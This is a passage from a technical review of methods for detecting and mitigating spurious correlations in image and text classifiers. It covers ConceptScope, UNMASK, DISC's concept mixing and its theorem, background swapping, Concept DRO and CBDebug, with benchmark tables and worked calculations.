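Choi and Lim first checked whether the SAE detects concepts that people had labelled. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.72 over six datasets. Captions from LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, scored 0.58 when a language model searched them for the same concepts. The comparison favours the SAE somewhat, because the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best dictionary entry and cut-off for each concept.

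The ConceptScope paper tests whether its method finds known biases. For each bias, it takes the ten test images in which the flagged concept is strongest and counts how many show the known spurious attribute. NICO++ has six classes, each paired with a background such as rocks or water in 75%, 90% or 95% of its training images.

| Test set | ConceptScope | ViG-Bias | FACTS | DOMINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
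| Waterbirds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| NICO++ (75%) | 72.9% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 24.0% |
| NICO++ (90%) | 73.1% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 24.0% |
| NICO++ (95%) | 74.0% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 24.0% |

The other three methods train a classifier and group its errors, whereas ConceptScope examines only the dataset. ConceptScope performs substantially better than they do on NICO++, but that test measures how well a method finds planted biases, not how many of the other biases it flags are wrong.

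CLIP's own biases could also skew the method's results. To test this, Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP matched the ocean pictures more closely to the word "albatross" (0.281, compared with 0.252). The method still correctly treated "ocean" as context, because its alignment scores on the two backgrounds were only 0.83 and 0.88, compared with 1.05 and 1.15 for "seabird". This is reassuring, but the test covered only one kind of bird. The method also sorted concepts very similarly with three versions of CLIP, each trained on different data, though these versions may share some biases.

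ConceptScope found that about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles in ImageNet were on beaches and only 15% were underwater. This skew doesn't prove that a given classifier relies on beaches, but ConceptScope also reports indirect evidence that the flagged concepts matter. It tested 34 ImageNet classifiers on images grouped by how strongly the target and bias concepts appeared. Accuracy was highest when both were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower again when only the bias was strong, and lowest when both were weak. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as object size.

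The sorting relies on CLIP's knowledge, and Choi and Lim say that medical images would need an SAE trained on such images and perhaps a different encoder. Hiding a region also works only for concepts with a location, so the method probably could not hide an image's overall colour tint.

### What judgement and statistics can each detect

Statistical association alone can't separate core features from spurious ones. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured mutual information, which is how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. In a film dataset, features of appearance and surroundings had more mutual information with the genre than several core features did. DISC's concept sensitivity measures variation instead of strength, but it misses cues that never vary, such as a collar on every dog, which a person reading the word "collar" would readily flag.

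The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from text classifiers. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read examples without their labels and propose surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. They kept the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then rewrote sentences to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed.

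They compared this procedure with simpler ways of choosing patterns for a toxic-comment classifier. They used the chosen patterns to form groups, then retrained only the last layer on balanced groups.

| How the patterns were chosen | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| Statistics on single words | 64.8% |
| Language model alone | 65.1% |
| Statistics on single words, with the association test | 68.2% |
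| Language model, association test and rewriting check | 71.8% |

Judgement and statistics worked about equally well alone, and combining them worked better. But the ranking depends on the retraining method. With a different retraining method, simple word statistics reached 69.3% and the full procedure reached 66.0%.

The word statistics failed because their top ten words were all insults, which predict toxicity because they are toxic. None referred to the identity groups, such as religions, that the test uses to measure bias. The language model's patterns covered six of the eight groups.

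However, a pattern can look spurious and predict the label without influencing the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns that looked spurious and predicted the label in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The language model BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa on six. One pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold, yet neither model relied on it. CBDebug is less exposed to this problem because people see only concepts that the bottleneck uses.

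The rewriting check has limits too. In movie reviews, sentiment words were strongly associated with the label, but removing them while preserving the sentiment had no significant effect on the predictions, as we would expect from a model that understands the review. An edit can also change more than the intended pattern, so the measured effect may be too large.

Judgement is weakest on artefacts that nobody has thought of. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on the hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. TCAV detected the stripes when they were among the tested concepts, but struggled to detect the blur even when it was also tested. People would readily agree that blur is irrelevant to a child's bone age, but they first need a method that brings it to their attention. Error statistics can help, because people may notice that a cluster of misclassified images looks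 odd before they can say why.

Sometimes the two approaches disagree because the user has a goal that the data doesn't reflect. Enouen and Galhotra point out that an expert may keep a spurious concept that will work well in practice, or remove a core concept to see what the model would use instead. For example, the background may be a good clue if a camera will only ever photograph birds at one lake.

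## Retraining with concept images mixed into the other classes

Based on its scores, DISC blends concept images into the training images of other classes, such as beds into photographs of dogs, and leaves the labels unchanged. Wu and colleagues call this the cure step. They attribute the shortcut to a cue being more common in some classes than in others. If the cue is equally common in every class, it no longer helps predict the label.

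### From sensitivities to blended images

Each class has its own sampling probabilities. For class $y$, DISC keeps the sensitivities $S_i$ of the concepts whose dominant class is $y$, sets the others to zero, and divides by the total:

$$P_i^{(y)} = \frac{S_i H_i^{(y)}}{\sum_m S_m H_m^{(y)}}, \qquad H_i^{(y)} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i' = y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the invented example from the section on concept sensitivity, "bed", "wrinkle" and "whiskers" had sensitivities of 0.127, 0.047 and 0.002. DISC would therefore sample a picture of a bed 72% of the time, a wrinkled texture 27% of the time and whiskers 1% of the time. It would mix these pictures into dog images, and mix pictures of concepts tied to dogs, such as "bench" and "tree" in Wu and colleagues' slides, into cat images.

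**Concept mixing** then blends each concept image $x_c$ into a training image $x$ from another class:

$$x' = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,x_c, \qquad y' = y, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(2,2)$$

The Beta(2,2) distribution has density $6\lambda(1-\lambda)$, so weights near 0.5 are the most likely, and about 57% fall between 0.3 and 0.7. The concept has more weight than the dog in half of the blends, and the dog's weight is below 0.2 in about one in ten. Ordinary mixup would adjust the label to match the weights, but here an image that is 80% bed is still labelled simply as a dog.

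DISC has no cut-off for calling a concept spurious, so stable concepts also get a small share of the draws, and those shares can add up. If "cat" had 100 stable concepts like "whiskers" instead of one, DISC would draw a stable concept about half the time.

Dividing by the total also discards the overall size of the sensitivities. If all three fell to a hundredth of their values, the probabilities would still be 72%, 27% and 1%. DISC therefore keeps mixing at full strength after the sensitivities have shrunk, and it mixes as much for a class with no serious shortcut as for one with a severe shortcut.

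The amount of mixing isn't matched to the imbalance either. In DISC's version of MetaShift, 62% of the training cats are on beds. If 72% of the blended dogs contained a bed, beds would be slightly more common with dogs than with cats.

Having many classes causes two further problems. FMoW has 62 classes and only 93 candidate concepts, so some classes probably aren't dominant for any concept. The formula then divides by zero, and an implementation would presumably skip those classes. A concept can also accompany two classes but have only one dominant class. If snow appeared with both wolves and huskies but "wolf" were dominant, DISC would still blend snow into the husky images.

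### What a pixel blend can imitate

The result looks like a double exposure. This imitates a colour cast or a surface texture reasonably well, since either can cover a whole photograph. But a dog lying on a bed looks unrealistic, because the bed shows through the dog, the dog looks faded, and neither casts a shadow on the other.

A network might learn to distinguish overlaid concepts from real ones. With two classes, a faint overlaid bed always comes with the label "dog", while a solid bed in an original photograph comes with "cat". A flexible network could learn both rules and keep its shortcut for real beds. DISC works only if overlaid and real concepts produce similar features. Its gains on Waterbirds suggest that they do to some extent, but Wu and colleagues don't test this directly.

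Core concepts are the most harmful ones for DISC to blend in by mistake. The candidate concepts for MetaShift include "cat". If DISC samples it, the network trains on images of a cat and a dog superimposed, often with the cat more visible, and learns to classify them as "dog".

Other methods make more realistic combinations. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), Roder and Schweighofer cut out the object and paste it onto another background. For Waterbirds, they marked which patches show the bird in 287 images and trained a detector on them. They used the detector to separate every bird from its background, filled the holes left in the backgrounds with an inpainting network, and recombined birds and backgrounds at random.

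They also tested a harder version of Waterbirds whose training set has no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Heavy augmentation" combines mixup, colour changes and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

| Method | With the rare groups in training | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
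| Best earlier method | 90.7% | 79.1% |

Background swapping beat the best earlier method by more than 2 percentage points in the first setting and by 13.1 in the second. Heavy augmentation didn't help in the first setting and was harmful in the second, so blending images is evidently not enough by itself. These results don't test DISC, however, because DISC brings in new images and chooses which classes receive them. Ordinary mixup blends training images with each other, all of which have the usual background in the second setting.

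Waterbirds also suits this method unusually well, because Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Realism seems to matter less than one might expect, since Roder and Schweighofer got strong results even when they filled the holes with scrambled pixels or left them empty. The main requirement is that the spurious cue lies outside the object, which rules out hairs that cross a skin lesion and gender in a photograph of a face.

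Another approach keeps the real background and replaces the animal. In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) first learn a text token that represents the appearance of each class. They then mask the cat in a photograph and have Stable Diffusion paint a dog in its place, leaving the bed's position, size and lighting unchanged.

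The danger is a wrong label. If the segmentation model misses the cat, the picture still shows a cat but now has the label "dog". Yazdan Parast and colleagues therefore keep a picture only if it passes two checks with an ERM network:

- The probability of the original class has to fall below that class's average over the training images.
- The repainted region has to contribute enough to the prediction of the new class.

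Pixel blending needs no mask, inpainting or filter, and it works for concepts without a location in the image, such as "blueness".

### Balancing a concept or deleting it

Wu and colleagues don't remove the beds from the cat pictures because, they argue, removing spurious attributes could add noise and make the network overfit. They cite *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020), but that paper supports the choice less clearly than the citation suggests.

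Khani and Liang study linear regression without noise. Core features $z$ determine both the target, $y = \theta^{*\top}z$, and the spurious feature, $s = \beta^{*\top}z$. With fewer training examples than features, many models fit the training data perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Their simplest case has two core features and one training example:

- The true target weights are $\theta^* = [2, 2]$, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$.
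- The training example is $z = [1, 0]$, with $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. It gives no information about $z_2$.
- A model without $s$ learns the weights $[2, 0]$.
- A model with $s$ can split the work and give weight 1 to both $z_1$ and $s$. The sum of squared weights is then 2 instead of 4.

Since $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, the second model in effect gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$. The right weight is 2, so using $s$ helps if $\alpha$ is closer to 2 than zero is. The spurious feature serves as an estimate of something missing from the training data. With more unseen features, the estimate can be right for some and wrong for others, so removing $s$ can help some groups and hurt others.

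The same pattern appeared in CelebA. Khani and Liang trained a small network on 1,000 labelled photographs to predict whether a person wears lipstick, with a label for earrings as an extra input. The last column shows their remedy, robust self-training. The model that uses the earrings label predicts lipstick for 50,000 unlabelled photographs. A second model, which doesn't use the earrings label, then trains on those predictions and the labelled data.

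| Group | Share of people | With earrings label | Without it | Without it, self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the label lowered average accuracy by one percentage point but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points. This is a good argument for removal for someone who cares about worst-group accuracy, as Wu and colleagues do. The experiment also differs from deleting beds, because the earrings remained visible in the photographs.

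In this linear setting, balancing and deletion can produce the same model. Suppose we add a copy of the training example with the same $z$ and $y$ but with $s = 0$. A model that fits both copies has to give $s$ a weight of zero, so it learns $[2, 0]$, as if $s$ had never been an input. Concept mixing does something similar when it adds a bed to an image of a dog and keeps the label. The better it works, the more its network should resemble one that never had the cue, including any loss of average accuracy.

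Khani and Liang also warn that balancing a dataset isn't enough. In one of their examples, $s$ is 1 in both training cases while the target is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so $s$ doesn't distinguish them. The fitted model still gives $s$ a weight of 1/3, because this makes the other weights smaller. The example is a little artificial, since a feature that is always 1 acts as a constant term. But in the general formula, too, the weight on $s$ depends on the core features as well as on how $s$ and the target occur together.

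The better reasons for DISC's choice are practical. To delete a bed from an image, someone has to find it, and deleting it can remove part of the cat too. Removal is also hard to define for a texture such as "wrinkle", which the cat's fur may share.

Removing one of two overlapping spurious features can increase a model's reliance on the other. In a small example by Khani and Liang, the weight on the first feature rises from 2/3 to 1 after the second is removed. In CelebA, removing hair colour as an input lowered accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%. A method such as DISC that suppresses "bed" should therefore keep checking whether the model has started relying on "curtain" instead.

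### The training loop

DISC does this by recomputing its scores during training. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM, and use its features and predictions to cluster the images within each class. This happens once.
2. Before each pass over the data, shuffle the cluster numbers and join the clusters into environments.
3. Fit the CAVs in the current network, compute every concept's dominant class and sensitivity, and convert the sensitivities into sampling probabilities.
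4. For each class, draw a batch of images from the other classes, blend in concept images according to that class's probabilities, and update the network.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training converges.

The pseudocode by Wu and colleagues draws only one batch per class between scorings, but their text describes one scoring per epoch (a full pass over the data), so step 4 presumably covers many batches. Every update in the pseudocode uses blended images, so the network trains on a nearly clean photograph only when $\lambda$ is close to 1.

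DISC therefore requires considerably more computation than ERM. In Wu and colleagues' example commands for MetaShift, the ERM network trains for 100 epochs and the DISC network for another 100. Fitting the CAVs adds to this, because the network has to process 33,600 concept images per epoch (150 for each of 224 concepts), compared with 1,123 training images.

On ISIC, the average sensitivity of the top three concepts fell almost to zero under DISC but rose under ERM. Sensitivities were fairly large at the start, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a new network's tendency to learn from spurious attributes first. Because the ERM network's sensitivities did not shrink too, it must still have been making errors on some training images, or its features must have grown.

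On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues found that average sensitivity to the landbird concepts again fell between the beginning and end of DISC's training. They report the same pattern across their datasets. But they give no ERM curve for Waterbirds, so the fall there could simply mean that the network had fitted its training data.

Their slides describe the goal as a state in which training on different subsets no longer changes the importance of any concept. They call this a necessary condition for an ideal model. It isn't sufficient, because a model relying on a cue that never varies would also meet it.

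Wu and colleagues also tried fixing the scores in advance, which did worse on all four datasets. On FMoW and ISIC, fixed scores removed the strongest spurious correlations, but others could become more severe. We would expect this from Khani and Liang's result on overlapping features.

However, the fixed scores came from the ERM network after it had finished training, which may be too late to compute them. In the earlier calculation with cats on beds, a network that already relied on beds had sensitivities of 0.0002 for "bed" and 0.019 for "whiskers". With those scores, DISC would draw whiskers about 99% of the time and blend them into dog images. A fairer test would compare recomputing the scores with fixing them from the first epoch.

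Recomputing doesn't necessarily correct mistakes, either. Suppose DISC blends beds into so many dog images that the network starts to associate beds with dogs, and gives "cat" a probability of only 60% for cats on beds but 95% for other cats. DISC computes its scores on the original photographs, where correcting those errors means associating beds with cats. "Bed" then has a sensitivity of 0.01, "whiskers" has 0.008, and "cat" remains the dominant class for both. DISC would keep adding beds to dog images more often than any other concept, although it has already added too many.

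### The theorem

Wu and colleagues prove that DISC has a lower test error than ERM in a simplified model. The model has two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and describes each image by its core and spurious concepts:

$$x_{\text{inv}} = y\mu + \varepsilon_{\text{inv}}, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = \gamma_y^{(i)} + \varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$$

The vector $\mu$ gives the strength of each core concept. An entry of $\gamma_y^{(i)}$ is 1 if a spurious concept is present in class $y$ in environment $i$, and 0 otherwise. The noise terms are Gaussian. In the test data, $\gamma$ is zero, so the spurious concepts contain only noise. The classifier is linear and minimises squared error.

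The theorem makes three groups of assumptions:

- The two classes have no spurious concepts in common, and the presence of each spurious concept varies across environments by more than a fixed amount.
- As the number of core concepts $p_1$ grows, the strength of each one shrinks to zero. The noise in the core concepts stays within fixed bounds.
- The number of training images $n$ grows faster than $p_1$, and the number of spurious concepts stays fixed.

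If $n$ is large enough, DISC then converges exponentially fast, and with probability approaching 1

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{test}}\big[\hat C_{\text{DISC}}(x) \neq y\big] < \mathbb{P}_{\text{test}}\big[\hat C_{\text{ERM}}(x) \neq y\big]$$

The proof works by comparing the weights on the spurious concepts. Let $\tilde\gamma_y$ be the average of $\gamma_y^{(i)}$ over the environments, and let $c_{-y}$ be what mixing adds to class $y$. Wu and colleagues give the spurious weights as

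$$\hat\gamma_{\text{DISC}} = \Big(\sum_y (\tilde\gamma_y + c_{-y})(\tilde\gamma_y + c_{-y})^\top + I\Big)^{-1} \sum_y y\,(\tilde\gamma_y + c_{-y})$$

ERM has the same formula without the $c_{-y}$ terms.

For example, suppose "bed" accompanies cats and "bench" accompanies dogs, so the averages are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If mixing adds a share $c$ of each concept to the other class, these become $(1, c)$ and $(c, 1)$, and the formula gives

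$$\hat\gamma_{\text{DISC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2+c^2 & 2c \\ 2c & 2+c^2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} (1-c)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1-c}{1+(1-c)^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without mixing, a bed counts 0.5 towards "cat" and a bench 0.5 towards "dog". Balancing the data halfway ($c = 0.5$) reduces these weights by only a fifth, to 0.4. At $c = 1$, where both concepts are equally common in both classes, the weights fall to zero.

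### Gaps in the proof

One step of the proof is wrong as written. It replaces $\tilde\gamma_y\tilde\gamma_y^\top + c_{-y}c_{-y}^\top$ with $(\tilde\gamma_y + c_{-y})(\tilde\gamma_y + c_{-y})^\top$, on the grounds that the two vectors have no nonzero entries in common. That makes their inner product zero, but the replacement adds the outer products $\tilde\gamma_y c_{-y}^\top$ and $c_{-y}\tilde\gamma_y^\top$, which don't vanish. In the example, they produce the off-diagonal $2c$. A later line of the proof drops them.

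The cross terms belong in the formula if a bed and a bench can appear in the same picture, as they do when DISC blends a bed into a photograph of a dog on a bench. Without the cross terms, the weight would be $(1-c)/(2+c^2)$, or 0.22 at $c = 0.5$ instead of 0.4. Both are smaller than ERM's 0.5.

The proof also treats core and spurious concepts as uncorrelated, although both depend on the label. If we include that correlation and solve the least-squares problem for the example, the weight on the spurious concepts relative to the core ones is proportional to $1-c$. If the core concepts alone give an error of 15.9%, the test error is 20.7% without mixing, 17.3% at $c = 0.5$ and 15.9% at $c = 1$. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds in this example, even though parts of the proof don't.

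Mixing can fail when a spurious concept is less common. The last part of the proof takes every entry of $\tilde\gamma_y$ to be 0 or 1, but the theorem assumes that each spurious concept is present in some environments and absent from others, so its average must lie between 0 and 1. If that average is $g$ for both concepts, the weight in the formula becomes $(g-c)/(1+(g-c)^2)$. For concepts present in one of three environments, ERM's weight is 0.30. Adding a share of 0.9 changes it to −0.43, so a bed now counts towards "dog" more strongly than it used to count towards "cat". In this formula, mixing increases the size of the weight once $c$ exceeds $2g$.

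Another gap is in the proof's conclusion that DISC almost always draws spurious concepts. The proof shows that each core concept's sensitivity goes to zero, but the number of core concepts grows at the same time, so their combined sensitivity, which is proportional to $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, needn't shrink. With 10,000 core concepts of strength 0.01, for example, $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is still 1. DISC could therefore keep blending in core concepts at a steady rate, which is the same problem as with the 100 "whiskers" concepts.

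### Where real data depart from the assumptions

DISC's version of MetaShift is closest to the theorem's setting, because its two classes share no spurious objects and its test photographs contain none of them. Waterbirds fits less well, because some landbirds are on water, 77% of the training images show landbirds, and half of the test images have the misleading background. The misleading backgrounds favour DISC on the worst group, since a reversed cue does more harm than a missing one. But the cue still helps on images with the usual background, so ERM could do better there.

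The assumption that core concepts stay the same across environments while spurious ones vary can also fail, for the reasons given in the section on concept sensitivity.

The theorem also omits most of the problems that can arise in an image. It assumes that the network has already learned every concept well, so it doesn't account for errors in the CAVs. It also assumes that a concept image contains one concept and nothing else, and that adding it leaves the rest of the picture at full strength, whereas the real blend fades the dog by a factor of $\lambda$.

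Finally, the theorem requires far more training images than core concepts. Khani and Liang's argument against deletion concerns the case with fewer examples than features. MetaShift has 1,123 training images and ISIC has 1,826, while the ResNet-50 that Wu and colleagues train on them has 2,048 features in its last layer. If each feature counts as a concept, these experiments match Khani and Liang's case, and the theorem does not apply.

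## Retraining with weights, groups and filters derived from concepts

DISC weakens a shortcut by changing the content of the training images. Another option is to keep the images as they are and change how much weight each one gets in training. Only 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set are on land, and a network trained with enough weight on those 56 would have to learn what a waterbird looks like. Group DRO works this way, but it needs group labels for the training and validation images, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that these often don't exist. A concept score for each image can replace the group labels and takes less work to obtain.

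### Concept DRO

Concept DRO starts from the user's own pictures of a suspected attribute, such as land and water scenes, and turns them into group labels:

1. Train a network by ERM and keep everything before its last layer as a feature extractor, $f$.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the land pictures from the water pictures. Its CAV, $v$, points towards land.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between $v$ and the features $f(x)$ of every training and validation image.
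4. Fit a two-part Gaussian mixture to these similarities. Label the images in the part with the higher mean "land" and the rest "water".
5. Combine these labels with the class labels to get four groups, and run Group DRO on them.

The mixture sets the cut-off between land and water automatically. For an attribute with more than two values, the method fits one CAV per value and assigns a random value to any image that matches none of them.

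During training, Group DRO keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and updates it after every batch:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

Here $L_g$ is the group's average loss in the batch and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. A group with a high loss keeps gaining weight until the network improves on that group.

Yang and colleagues tested Concept DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured digits. The digits form five classes of two digits each, and each class mostly appears in its own colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

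| Method | Information about groups | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.4% | 76.2% | 54.9% |
| Concept DRO | Concept images | 69.3% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| JTT | Validation labels | 74.5% | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation labels | 74.7% | 89.9% | 88.9% |

Yang and colleagues highlight that Concept DRO beats methods that need no group labels by up to 12.6 points on Waterbirds and 33.1 on CelebA. Both figures are comparisons with GEORGE, the only such method they tested besides ERM. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists stronger methods. MaskTune, which hides the regions a network relied on and retrains it, reached 86.4% on Waterbirds. XRM, which infers groups from a network's mistakes, reached 89.8% on CelebA. Concept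 DRO beats MaskTune by 2.4 points on Waterbirds but trails XRM by 1.8 on CelebA. It also loses to GEORGE on the digits, where colour and shape form clusters clean enough for a clustering method to find with little help.

The comparison with Group DRO is more impressive. On CelebA, the method used 100 generated pictures instead of gender labels for more than 180,000 faces, and it scored 0.9 points lower than Group DRO.

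The inferred labels are often wrong. On Waterbirds, their average precision was 76.3% and their average recall 83.9%. If these are averages over the four groups in the training set, precision in the two rare groups must be only a little over half, because the common groups are so large that nearly every image assigned to them belongs there. The inferred groups are still useful because a network that classifies by background gets almost every image right in the common groups and about half wrong in an inferred rare group. The rare group therefore still has by far the highest loss, and its weight increases.

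This stops working if the CAV is bad enough. The vaguest prompt on Waterbirds produced such a CAV, and Concept DRO then did worse than ERM. The user might not notice, because Concept DRO also chooses its final model by accuracy on the worst *inferred* group, which is unreliable when the inferred labels are wrong.

Concept-based labels also work with other training methods. CNC trains a network to give similar features to images that share a class but differ in the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.2% with concept-based labels and 88.7% with true labels. On CelebA, it reached 87.2% and 88.4%, respectively.

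### Permutation weighting in CBDebug

Concept DRO handles one attribute with a few distinct values. CBDebug starts from a list of concepts that a person or a language model has marked as spurious, such as "lake", "harbor" and "forest", and each image has a continuous score for each concept. Grouping images by these scores would require another clustering step and might leave some groups nearly empty. Enouen and Galhotra therefore use permutation weighting, an existing technique that works with the scores directly.

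Let $v_i$ be the scores of image $i$ on the marked concepts, and $y_i$ its class. CBDebug makes a copy of the list of pairs $(v_i, y_i)$ and shuffles the classes in the copy, which destroys any link between concepts and classes. It then trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. If $\eta(y_i, v_i)$ is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled list, the image's weight is

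$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i, v_i)}$$

A waterbird in a forest is rare in the real data but fairly common after shuffling. If the classifier gives it a probability of 0.8, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A waterbird on a lake might get a probability of 0.3, which makes its weight 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

The formula works because of what the best possible classifier would output. With equally long lists, its odds for a pair are the pair's frequency in the shuffled data divided by its frequency in the real data:

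$$u = \frac{p(v)\,p(y)}{p(v,y)}$$

Weighting each image by this ratio makes concepts and classes independent in the weighted distribution. We can therefore calculate what the weights on Waterbirds would be if the concept scores predicted the background perfectly, and compare them with the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one randomly chosen participant.

| Group | Training images | Average weight in CBDebug | Weight for independence |
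|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

CBDebug's weights weaken the correlation between bird type and background but don't remove it. In the original data, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land. With CBDebug's average weights, the shares become 88% and 39%. If background were independent of bird type, both would be 74%, the share of land backgrounds in the whole training set. A network trained on the weighted data can therefore still improve its predictions by using the background, though much less than before.

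Some of the shortfall comes from the concept scores, which indicate the background imperfectly, and some from the classifier. Enouen and Galhotra use five-fold cross-validation to estimate each image's weight with a classifier that wasn't trained on that image, and average the weights over five shuffles. The average weight for images of waterbirds on land was 5.5 with two folds and 8.3 with ten.

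Weighting needs enough examples of each group, however good the classifier is. If the training set had no waterbirds on land, there would be none to weight. With only a few, their weights would be so large that those few photographs could dominate training.

### Augmenting the low-weight images

CBDebug's second tool is meant for this problem. It adds marked concepts to images that fit the shortcut, which are the ones with low weights. The probability of altering an image is

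$$p_i = \left(\frac{u_{\max}-u_i}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma = 2$ for most datasets. If the weights ran from 0 to 10, for example, CBDebug would alter 88% of images with a weight of 0.6, 50% of those with a weight of 2.9 and 8% of those with a weight of 7.1. The class label stays the same.

For Post-hoc CBM, it blends a generated concept image into the photograph, as DISC does, but more weakly, always giving the photograph 75% of the weight. For PIP-Net, it pastes five small patches showing marked concepts into the image.

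CBDebug adds a concept chosen at random from the whole list. An image of a waterbird on a lake might receive bamboo, as in Enouen and Galhotra's example, but it might also receive another lake. DISC avoids this by adding only concepts tied to other classes, but CBDebug's marks don't record which class a concept is tied to.

### CBDebug's results

After the six participants marked concepts, Enouen and Galhotra retrained each model in several ways. They fine-tuned all of PIP-Net but only the last layer of Post-hoc CBM. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations, which are across three starting models in the first row and six sessions in the other rows.

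| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 52.4% ± 2.0 | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 84.5% ± 2.2 |
| Removal alone | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 55.0% ± 2.6 | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 73.9% ± 15.0 |
| Removal and plain retraining | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 53.3% ± 2.1 | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 84.4% ± 2.7 |
| Augmentation alone | 75.5% ± 2.9 | 55.6% ± 3.3 | 25.9% ± 11.4 | 86.3% ± 4.5 |
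| Weighting alone | 74.2% ± 4.8 | 56.1% ± 1.3 | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 87.3% ± 1.8 |
| CBDebug (both) | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 57.3% ± 3.1 | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 89.3% ± 1.3 |

The largest gain is 26.1 points, for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, and all of it comes from weighting. Augmentation alone had no effect there, and adding it to weighting lowered the average by 3.7 points, which means little given a standard deviation of about 16 over six sessions. Even after the gain, accuracy on the worst group is only 51.9%, about what guessing would give with two classes.

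PIP-Net had a much better baseline and gained less, 7.5 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 on MetaShift. For this model, the combination did beat both of its parts, by about 4 points on Waterbirds and 1 on MetaShift.

Enouen and Galhotra tried Learning from Failure, which needs no human marking and puts more weight on images that are hard for a deliberately biased network. With PIP-Net it reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. Compared with this, the participants' marks added about 4 points on one dataset and perhaps 1 on the other. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that also uses marked patches but penalises the network for responding to them, made no difference on either dataset (71.6% and 52.4%).

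Enouen and Galhotra were able to add two datasets by having GPT-3.5-turbo, rather than people, mark the concepts. They used Post-hoc CBM for both. The ISIC figures are AUROC.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 84.5% ± 2.2 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 3.7 |
| Removal alone | 2.5% ± 1.1 | 79.6% ± 12.7 | 6.5% ± 9.1 | 41.7% ± 16.9 |
| Removal and plain retraining | 38.0% ± 5.5 | 83.0% ± 2.2 | 22.2% ± 5.9 | 37.7% ± 5.9 |
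| Augmentation alone | 32.9% ± 6.7 | 84.4% ± 4.8 | 38.9% ± 12.6 | 18.6% ± 8.1 |
| Weighting alone | 61.9% ± 15.8 | 84.1% ± 5.2 | 53.3% ± 5.3 | 52.6% ± 5.2 |
| CBDebug (both) | 58.3% ± 6.0 | 87.5% ± 2.8 | 51.3% ± 3.9 | 58.0% ± 11.6 |

The gain on CelebA was 42.6 points, the largest in the paper, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On ISIC, CBDebug improved the model's ranking of lesions from worse than chance to slightly better than chance.

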